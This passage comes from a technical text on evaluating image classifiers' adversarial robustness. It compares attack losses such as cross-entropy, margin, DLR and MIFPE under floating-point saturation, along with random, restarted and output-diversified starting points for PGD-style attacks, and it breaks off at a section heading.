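In a second experiment, Mahmood and colleagues attacked six models with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran it once with cross-entropy and once with the difference between the two logits. The results for the three convolutional networks, as robust accuracy on 1,000 bubble images, include:

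| Model and training set | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.304 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
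| | Logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| | Logit difference | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0 | 0.453 |
| | Logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 places no real limit on the attack, so true robust accuracy is 0 for any model that predicts each class for at least one input. For ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, measured robust accuracy was 1.000 when the attack used cross-entropy and 0 when it used the logit difference. For SimpleCNN, it was 0.500 with cross-entropy, as expected if the attack succeeded on every non-mark and failed on every mark. This is consistent with the counts of zero gradients, which occurred for almost all the marks and none of the non-marks.

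The two losses gave identical results on the SVM, and their results differed by at most 0.002 on CaiT, a vision transformer. Changing the loss therefore mattered most where the gradient had vanished.

However, the number of zero gradients did not predict the size of the error. At 8/255, close to the budget of the counting experiment, neither cross-entropy nor the logit difference found any adversarial examples for ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, even though all 1,000 bubble images had a zero gradient at the first step. The same architecture trained on Gray-C had zero gradients on only 179 images, but its robust accuracy was 0.304 under cross-entropy and 0 under the logit difference. The counting and accuracy experiments used different versions of PGD, and the count covers only the first step, so an attack that starts with nonzero gradients can still reach a saturated region later.

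### When 64-bit arithmetic helps

Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic, but the thresholds above predict its effect:

- **Gaps of about 17 to 37:** 64-bit arithmetic restores the correct class's term. Converting the logits to 64 bits just before the loss is enough, because the resulting gradients are large enough to survive conversion back to 32 bits.
- **Gaps of about 37 to 745:** The gradient is non-zero, but it lacks the correct class's term unless the code subtracts the largest logit as described above. For gaps beyond about 87, the rest of the backward pass should also run in 64 bits, since converting the gradient back to 32 bits can erase it.
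- **Gaps above about 745:** The gradient is zero in 64 bits too.

Swatch B's gap of 36.6 is at the edge of the first range, so its correct-class term is nonzero in 64-bit arithmetic but has a rounding error of about 70%. For swatch A, 64-bit arithmetic would make only the wrong class's term nonzero.

Some published models far exceed all these limits. Yu and Xu measured the gaps of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The gaps were below 1 for a model trained with hypersphere embedding and below 10 for one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. For Neural Level Sets, a third defence, they were in the thousands, up to about 25,000.

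Yu and Xu also ran PGD at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision and found nearly the same robust accuracy at all three. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. But they used the TRADES model, whose gaps are too small for 32-bit underflow, so the result does not apply to models with gaps between 17 and 745. For those models, 64-bit arithmetic is a useful diagnostic. As a routine remedy, it is slower than changing the loss, and it fails on a model like Neural Level Sets.

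### Four losses that survive large logits

The simplest replacement is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss:

margin = (largest wrong-class logit) − z_y

The CW loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of those two logits, so softmax probabilities don't shrink it. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100 and leaves its signs unchanged. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient, since the loss depends on scale. Dividing the logits by a huge enough number would make the gradient underflow to zero. An L2 attack could fail well before that, once the gradient's norm became comparable with the small constant that library code adds to it when normalizing.

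Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to remove this dependence:

DLR = margin / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change DLR. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. The denominator also favours points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them.

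DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator for their two-class models. The "DLR" in their results is thus a margin loss. The version of DLR that aims at a chosen class t needs four classes:

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The extra logit prevents a plateau. If t were the third-ranked class and the denominator were still z_(1) − z_(3), the ratio would equal −1 at every nearby point and its gradient would be zero.

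Yu and Xu chose to repair cross-entropy instead. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by their own gap before the softmax:

MIFPE = CE(z / Δ, y)

The code treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates, so the division rescales the gradient without adding terms. After the division, the gap between the top two logits is always 1. Dividing by one fixed constant, as Croce and Hein did in their test, is cruder because a constant that suits one image can leave the softmax saturated on another. MIFPE chooses a new divisor for each image at each step. If the top two logits are exactly tied, Δ is zero, so an implementation has to guard against division by zero.

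Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed gap of 1 with a calculated one:

T-MIFPE = CE(t* · z / Δ, y)

While the model still classifies the image correctly, t* is the value of t that maximises (t/Δ)(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability after scaling. This quantity multiplies the gradient of the logit gap. Rounding error has a fixed upper limit in their analysis, so it distorts the gradient least when the quantity is largest. For two classes, the maximum is at t = 1 + e^−t, or about 1.28, close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu chose by experiment. For ten classes, it is at about 2.1 if the nine wrong classes have equal logits.

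For the general case, Yu and colleagues give

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B is the sum of exp(t(zⱼ − z_(1))/Δ) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by zⱼ − z_(1). They treat B and S as constants when they solve for t*, but both depend on t. The formula is therefore an equation to solve numerically, and the attack has to solve it again at every step because the logits change.

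Three logits are enough to compare the losses. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 6 and 2, and then multiply all three by 100:

| Loss | Value at (10, 6, 2) | Value at (1000, 600, 200) | 32-bit gradient after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0 | Zero |
| Margin | −4 | −400 | 100 times larger |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | Unchanged |
| MIFPE | 0.408 | 0.408 | Unchanged |
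| T-MIFPE (t* ≈ 1.15) | 0.350 | 0.350 | Unchanged |

### The losses on defended CIFAR-10 models

Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss, using the same momentum and step-size schedule throughout. The L∞ budget was 8/255, or 0.031 for Neural Level Sets and TRADES. They compared the results with those of AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on the same models. This is the robust accuracy for five of them, in per cent:

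| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Level Sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

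Neural Level Sets is the clearest case of saturation. It classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly, and PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered that accuracy. The margin loss almost halved it, bringing it within 0.3 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack.

This is also the classifier with the almost entirely zero gradient that Croce and Hein attacked successfully after dividing its logits by a constant (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000). Dividing helped because it shrank the gaps between the logits. With a gap of 10,000, the gradient rounds to zero in any of the three formats, but dividing by 1,000 reduces the gap to 10, which is small enough to avoid this in 32 bits.

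DLR did 5 points worse than the plain margin on Neural Level Sets, so a scale-independent loss is not necessarily the strongest choice. Croce and Hein found larger differences favoring DLR. On one network from bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs both images and labels, the best PGD run with the margin loss left 56.71% robust accuracy and the best with DLR left 35.15%. Across their 43 models with an L∞ budget, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR.

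T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by 0.03 points on Neural Level Sets, or three of the 10,000 test images, and the margin loss did slightly better than both. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so these differences are too small to rank the three losses. The case for MIFPE is its consistency, since it beat cross-entropy on all five models in the table, while the margin and DLR losses each did worse than cross-entropy on three.

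Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's advantage on unsaturated models to smaller rounding errors. In their runs on the TRADES model, attacks with cross-entropy quickly brought the correct class's lead close to 0 but then stalled, whereas attacks with MIFPE crossed the boundary. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because PGD with cross-entropy did hardly any better when they tested it in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller than in 32-bit. Rescaling could instead help because Δ is small near the boundary, so dividing by it spreads the logits apart and concentrates the softmax on the strongest wrong classes.

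### Why the margin loss can do worse than cross-entropy

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training aims to move the decision boundary as far as possible from each training image. On the MMA model in the table, robust accuracy was about 1 point higher under the margin loss than under cross-entropy, and all five losses left it at least 7 points higher than AutoAttack did. Rounding error cannot explain most of that gap, because MIFPE and T-MIFPE, which were designed to reduce it, closed the gap by less than 1 point.

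Yu and Xu blame the logits that the margin and DLR losses leave out. The margin uses only the correct class and the strongest wrong class, while cross-entropy uses every class. To test this on TRADES, they scaled the logits so that a chosen number of classes underflowed and dropped out of the gradient. The attack became stronger as more classes contributed to the gradient, but only by about 1 percentage point in total. Removing more classes also required larger logits, which change the weights of the remaining classes and increase the rounding error, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

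Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. In some models these parts point in opposite directions, and following the larger one leaves the attack stuck without an adversarial example.

Their illustration has a single input value, x = 0, and a budget of 2. The attack succeeds only if it moves left. Suppose the wrong logit rises to the left, contributing −1 to the slope, while the correct logit falls to the right, contributing +3. The total is +2, so the attack moves right and stops at x = 2, where the model is still correct. Following the wrong logit alone would have taken it to x = −2, where it would have succeeded. The gradient hasn't vanished or been rounded to zero, so neither counting zeros nor using 64-bit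 arithmetic would reveal the problem.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance with a ratio. They take the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs and split them by whether the wrong or the correct logit's part is larger. They add up the absolute values of the margin gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a warning but does not measure robustness. For example, a model trained with MART had a higher ratio than one trained with sensible adversarial training, but it was about 11 points more robust under their strongest single untargeted attack.

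That attack, margin decomposition, spends its first 20 steps on only one part of the margin loss, alternating between the two parts from one restart to the next. It spends the other 80 steps on the full margin. Ma and colleagues tested it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on five of them, in per cent, was:

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | DLR | Margin decomposition | DLR on every target class |
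|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.49 | 51.22 | 44.70 | 44.52 |
| MMA training | 47.96 | 48.10 | 46.39 | 43.82 | 41.72 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 38.55 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 35.94 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 37.53 |

On six of the 17 models, including the last four in the table, margin decomposition left robust accuracy more than 2 points lower than the best existing single attack without a target class. An attack that uses DLR and targets every wrong class in turn lowered it further (last column), without separating the two parts of the loss. This weakens the case that imbalance between those parts is the whole explanation. Much of the difficulty may lie in choosing which wrong class to target.

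Ma and colleagues' account of MMA training fits both explanations. MMA perturbs each training image only until the model misclassifies it, then moves the boundary away from that point. This maximises the distance to the nearest boundary, which they argue leaves all the wrong classes about equally far away. The wrong logits then change little when the pixels change, so the correct logit dominates the gradient. Nearly equal wrong classes would also let the strongest one change from step to step, which would disturb a margin attack more than one that uses all the logits. That could explain the extra point or so by which the margin attack trails cross-entropy, although neither group tested this directly.

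Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less extreme probabilities, has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary network with and without it. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% without smoothing and 10.86% with it, but margin decomposition reduced both to 0%. With standard adversarial training, smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this apparent gain came from the attack's failure, since accuracy under margin decomposition changed only from 44.70% to 44.54%.

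When the 32-bit gradient loses its correct-class term, what remains is close to the gradient of the strongest wrong logit alone. Ma and colleagues found that attacking this logit alone worked better than attacking the full margin on the four most imbalanced models they examined, but worse on a model from standard adversarial training. Losing the term can therefore help or harm an attack, depending on the model.

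### Starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR

An attack can use different losses at different stages. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity modified Auto-PGD to use cross-entropy in its brief initialisation phase, where it calculates the first gradient, and DLR in the main loop. As a control, they reversed the order.

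On a CIFAR-10 model with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy alone and 68.23% with DLR alone. A combined attack that started with cross-entropy and then switched to DLR reduced it to 67.67%, while the reverse order gave 69.55%. Targeted DLR reduced it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds, compared with about 276 for the combined attack. On a TinyImageNet model, robust accuracy was 31.44% with the combined attack, 32.52% with DLR alone and 31.28% with the targeted attack. The combined attack reduced robust accuracy more than DLR alone on all 12 models tested.

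Another variant adds a few steps at the start that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. This lowered the CIFAR-10 result to 67.44% with the same amount of computation. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not tune the choice of rank, so another might work better.

All 12 models were robust and had no reported saturation, so the results may not carry over to an overconfident model. If the cross-entropy gradient is zero at the clean image, the first step has no direction and the attack can use only the DLR loss. Rescaling the logits for that step, as MIFPE does, should restore the gradient.

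Cross-entropy also has an advantage on classifiers with random parts, where an adversarial example has to stay misclassified as the model's output varies. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the predicted label has changed. In nine tests of such classifiers by Croce and Hein, Auto-PGD always produced lower robust accuracy with cross-entropy than with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. A tester who switches to another loss because cross-entropy saturates should therefore also run cross-entropy on rescaled logits.

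## Starting the attack away from the clean input

If an attack's loss measures how far the model's output is from its output on the clean image, the gradient is zero at the clean image but can be useful everywhere around it. In that case, moving the starting point slightly is enough to give the attack a gradient it can follow. A random start can also help when the gradient at the clean image is nonzero but points in a poor direction.

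### Why the clean image is a stationary point

Losses of this kind usually rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For an image x and a perturbation δ, it is

KL(δ) = Σ pᵢ(x) · log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) ), with the sum running over all classes

The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at δ = 0. Its gradient there is −Σ pᵢ∇log pᵢ, which equals −Σ ∇pᵢ. The probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the gradient of the KL divergence at δ = 0 is therefore zero for every image and every differentiable classifier.

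Differentiating a second time at δ = 0 gives the Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column for each pixel value:

F = Σ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ

For small perturbations, then,

KL(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, and its gradient is approximately Fδ

The gradient is zero at the clean image and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the model has F = [[4, 1.9], [1.9, 1]]. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the largest perturbations are the four corners (±ε, ±ε). ½δᵀFδ is 4.4ε² if both pixels move in the same direction, but only 0.6ε² if they move in opposite directions.

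Suppose the attack starts with the noise (0.001, −0.001), which points towards one of the poor corners. The gradient at that point is

Fδ = (4 × 0.001 − 1.9 × 0.001, 1.9 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.001) = (0.0021, 0.0009)

Both components are positive, so the signed step goes towards the corner (+ε, +ε), which is worth 4.4ε². This direction came from the gradient at the point the noise moved the attack to, not from the noise itself. The opposite noise, (−0.001, 0.001), would have led to (−ε, −ε), which is equally good.

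A few directions lead to a poor corner. In this example they fill a band about 2.4 degrees wide out of 180, so Gaussian noise would fall in it about 1.3% of the time. The gradient at the poor corner (+ε, −ε) is (2.1ε, 0.9ε), so an attack with more steps still moves towards the good corner.

Doubling the noise doubles the gradient but leaves its signs unchanged, so within limits the size of the noise matters little. The noise has to be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold and large enough to change the computed probabilities.

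### The initial noise in TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, met this problem when they designed TRADES. Their training loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs on the clean image and on a perturbed copy. PGD searches for the copy that maximises this difference. They measure the difference with cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as the KL divergence because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the copy.

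They note that the clean image is a global minimiser with zero gradient, and therefore start from

x′ = x + 0.001 · N(0, I)

where N(0, I) is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel. On CIFAR-10 they then take 10 signed steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031. The noise is typically a seventh of one step and about 3% of the budget, so it has almost no direct effect on where the attack ends.

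With exact arithmetic and no noise, every PGD step would stay at x, and the second term would no longer train the model to treat nearby images alike. In floating-point arithmetic, the two sets of probabilities can differ in their last digits, and the computed gradient then consists of rounding error. A signed step along this gradient may move the attack away from x, but not reliably.

Anyone who attacks a model with a loss that is minimized at the clean image also needs to start away from that image, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary cross-entropy with the correct label rarely has this problem, because its minimum need not be at the clean image.

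### The power iteration in virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used the same noise more deliberately. Their method trains a model to keep its output steady under the small perturbation that would change it most. It compares the model's output with the model's own earlier output, so it needs no labels and can learn from unlabelled images. To find the perturbation, it

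1. draws a random direction d of length 1;
2. computes the gradient of the KL divergence at x + ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶;
3. rescales this gradient to length ε and adds it to the clean image.

The gradient in the second step is approximately ξFd, so one backward pass multiplies d by F without building F, which would have more than nine million entries for a 32 × 32 colour image. Miyato and colleagues call this matrix H, the Hessian of the divergence, which equals F at the clean image. Power iteration repeats this multiplication, rescaling the result each time, and converges to the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector is the direction that maximises ½δᵀFδ for a given L2 length.

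In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalues are about 4.92 and 0.08. The starting direction (0.71, −0.71) gives 0.3ε². Multiplying it by the matrix once gives the direction (0.92, 0.39), which reaches 99.8% of the maximum of 2.46ε².

Miyato and colleagues found, to their surprise, that one iteration was enough on their benchmarks. The structure of F helps explain this result. With K classes, F has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. For a ten-class model with 3,072 pixel values, a single multiplication by F therefore removes all noise outside a space of at most nine dimensions. A random direction achieves on average at most 9/3,072, or 0.3%, of the maximum.

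Their experiments include a version without the power iteration, which perturbs the image in the initial random direction. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, its test error was 18.56%, against 14.87% for the full method. On MNIST with 100 labels, the error was 6.81% without the power iteration and 1.36% with it. These figures measure accuracy on clean images, not robustness, but they show how much using the gradient improves on random noise.

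If an attack reuses this start with too small a ξ, rounding can erase much of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 10⁻⁶ spread over 3,072 pixel values changes a typical value by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding erases about 90% of the changes to values above 0.5. The noise in TRADES avoids this because it is about 50,000 times larger per pixel.

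### A random step before a single gradient step

The gradient at the clean image can also be large but misleading, as in Gomes's network trained on single-step adversarial examples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary version. But its single-step and multi-step perturbations had a cosine similarity of only 0.02, down from 0.13 in the ordinary version.

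Their remedy, R+FGSM, takes a random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ loss at x′)

The two step sizes add up to ε, so the result stays within the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. With α = ε/2, a pixel changes by the full ε if its random sign matches the gradient's and returns to its original value if not. On a linear model, R+FGSM would have only half the effect of FGSM on average. If it does better in practice, the gradient at the clean image must have been a poor indicator of how to increase the loss.

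Tramèr and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a variant of both attacks that steps towards the class the model considers least likely, instead of away from the correct one. They used ε = 16/256, α = ε/2 and 10,000 images. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
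| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The Inception v3 network with single-step training misclassified 22.0% of clean images, so one gradient step raised the error rate by less than 5 percentage points. Taking a random step first raised it by another 38 points. The random step also strengthened the attack on all three ordinary networks, which suggests that the loss is often less smooth at the image itself than a short distance away.

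On this network, an attack with a random first step even beat one with a gradient first step. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The comparison supports the slightly narrower claim that the random step was better preparation for the next gradient step. Both attacks finished with a gradient step, so the experiment did not test random noise alone.

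R+FGSM remains a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples until it classified more than 90% of them correctly, but 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 18.0%. The random step also makes the examples less likely to fool other models.

### Random starts and restarts in PGD

PGD can start at a random point too, and Mądry and colleagues draw it uniformly from the whole L∞ budget. Unlike R+FGSM, PGD has later steps that can undo a bad start if they reach far enough. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget has to travel 2ε to reach the other, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. Libraries differ in whether they use a random start by default, so a tester should check the setting. Torchattacks, for example, turns it on in its L2 version of PGD.

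With restarts, the tester runs the whole attack several times from different random points and counts the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Averaging the success rate over several runs instead gives the expected strength of a single run. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares image models with two types of attention mechanism, reports such averages as its main results. A second set of attacks with three starts per image succeeded more often but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable.

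How much restarts help depends on the loss around the image. Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 starting points and reached very similar losses, but the end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the perturbation budget. The attack had found many different adversarial perturbations, none much better than the rest, so more restarts could add little.

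Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the opposite in two inexpensive defences. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of pairs of clean images. Both left the loss surface full of local maxima. Robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, was:

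| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 1 start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The last two columns differ only in the number of starts. Restarts lower accuracy under attack by 34 points for the model with logit squeezing and by less than 5 for the adversarially trained one. Mosbach and colleagues had already lowered the first model's accuracy by nearly as much by changing the step size and number of steps. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide. With a uniformly random start, about a third of the pixels could not reach the edge they need to reach, even if every step went in the right direction.

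Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images. They marked the value −log 0.1, or about 2.3, above which a ten-class model must be wrong because the correct class has a probability below 0.1. On some images almost every run exceeded this value, while on others only runs from a few starting points did.

Restarts can also change a comparison between models. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing had higher accuracy than adversarial training under 10 steps of PGD (27.0% against 16.0%). With 400 steps, the two were nearly equal, at 7.0% and 7.6%. When the attack also used 100 starts, their accuracies fell to 1.7% and 6.7%.

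### How many restarts, and at what cost

If a single start succeeds on an image with probability q, then R independent starts all fail with probability (1 − q)ᴿ. If only one start in 1,000 succeeds on an image, 100 starts will all fail about 90% of the time, but 10,000 starts will almost never all fail. Observing 20 failures in a row rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of q above about 14%. For large R, the upper bound on q after R failures is roughly 3/R.

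The computation required is proportional to the number of steps times the number of starts. Mosbach and colleagues' strongest MNIST attack could use 2 million gradient computations on an image, compared with 40 for the default. Testers can reduce this by dropping each image as soon as one run succeeds, so that only the resistant images need the full number. To avoid the extra computation of restarts, *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) adds variety by randomising the step size within a single run.

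Running an attack for more steps does not replace restarting it from more points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 57.4% robust accuracy under a standard attack and 57.2% when the attack ran for 100 steps. An outside evaluation by Marius Mosbach, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, lowered the accuracy to 52.9%. That evaluation used 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 points, and the true effect of the restarts could be somewhat smaller or larger than the 4.3-point difference.

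Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation have no fixed budget to set how far from the clean image they should start. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) draws each new starting point at half the distance from the clean image to the closest adversarial example found so far, so the starting points move closer to the clean image as the attack finds smaller perturbations.

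Testers need to count successes across restarts differently if the classifier is random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that such a classifier will fail on an unchanged image if someone evaluates it often enough. A model that errs on a clean image 1% of the time has a 63% chance of erring at least once in 100 tries, so a tester who counts any single error as a successful attack would understate robustness. Testers can avoid this by evaluating each candidate image repeatedly and estimating how often the model gets it right.

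### Why uniform noise explores so little

A random start can help an attack on a saturated model, such as the three-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 50. This classifier's gap at the clean image is 230, and the 32-bit cross-entropy gradient is zero wherever the gap exceeds about 104. Gaussian noise of the size used in TRADES typically changes the gap by 2.5, which is far too little to reach a non-zero gradient. A uniform start within the budget of 0.1 reaches a point with a non-zero gradient about 21% of the time. PGD succeeds from any of those points, so 20 restarts would find the adversarial example with a probability of about 99%.

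This success does not carry over to real images. If the logit gap is linear in n pixel values with slopes of similar size, a signed step changes the gap in proportion to n, as in the εmn argument. With uniform noise, most of the pixels' contributions cancel, so the typical change grows only with the square root of n. The signed step's change is larger by a factor of √(3n), which is 96 for a 32 × 32 colour image. If the best perturbation could change the gap by 350, as in the three-pixel example, a uniform start would typically change it by less than 4, and practically every start would remain in the saturated region.

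### Output-diversified starts

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, spread the starting points according to the model's outputs instead of its inputs. For each restart, their method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, giving a vector w. From a random point in the budget, it then takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · z(xᵏ))) )

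Here z is the vector of logits and η is the step size. PGD or another attack then continues from the resulting point. Two steps with η = ε are usually enough, since together they can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

Tashiro and colleagues measured how much the logits varied between starting points on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using 100 images and ten starting points per image. The mean distance between the logits of two starting points was 0.38 with uniform noise and 6.41 with their method. Taking two ordinary PGD steps from the uniform starting points raised it only to 0.43, because PGD pushes them all in much the same direction.

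They then compared the two kinds of start using equal computation, by replacing the first two PGD steps with two diversifying steps. With 20 restarts on adversarially trained models, robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. They suggest that the MNIST model is closer to linear, so spreading the inputs already spreads its outputs fairly well.

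These differences understate how much less computation the diversified attack needs. On the CIFAR-10 model, it reduced robust accuracy to 44.45% with 20 restarts of 20 steps each, or 400 gradient computations per image. A carefully tuned PGD attack with uniform starts needed 180,000 to reach 44.51%, while a tuned version of the diversified attack reached 44.00% with 3,000. When Tashiro and colleagues varied the number of diversifying steps between 2 and 16 and adjusted their size, mean robust accuracy changed by at most 0.05 points.

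The public leaderboard that Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep for their TRADES model on CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern. The model's robust accuracy was 56.61% after 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% after 1,000, but 53.01% under PGD with output-diversified starts. Some of this difference may come from the loss rather than the starting points, because Tashiro and colleagues run PGD with the margin loss. In Yu and colleagues' tests of a TRADES model, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by more than a percentage point by itself.

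Diversified starts also suit overconfident models, because the weighted sum of logits bypasses the softmax. In the saturated three-pixel example, two steps of size ε reach the adversarial corner whenever class B's weight is positive, which is half the time. The attack that follows should still use a loss on the logits, or it may stall at starts that land elsewhere. If the logits themselves have no gradient, the diversifying steps fail too, and the attack has only the initial random point to start from.

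A tester can also use the additional runs to target different classes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the incorrect classes by the gap between the predicted class's logit and each class's own, divided by the norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients. This estimates the distance to each class as if the model were linear. Their attack scores the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD towards the nine with the smallest estimated distances. It needs about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on some where AutoAttack failed. However, the ranking uses gradients at the clean image, so it could select poor targets on a network like Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3, where those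 gradients are misleading.

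## Random steps when the gradient is zero during the attack

The gradient can also become zero during the attack, when a step moves the image onto a plateau or into a saturated region. Most attack libraries then leave the image unchanged. An attack can instead step in a random direction. In an image with thousands of pixels, a random direction is a very poor substitute for the gradient, but it can sometimes move the image to a point where the gradient is nonzero again.

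### What attack code does with a zero

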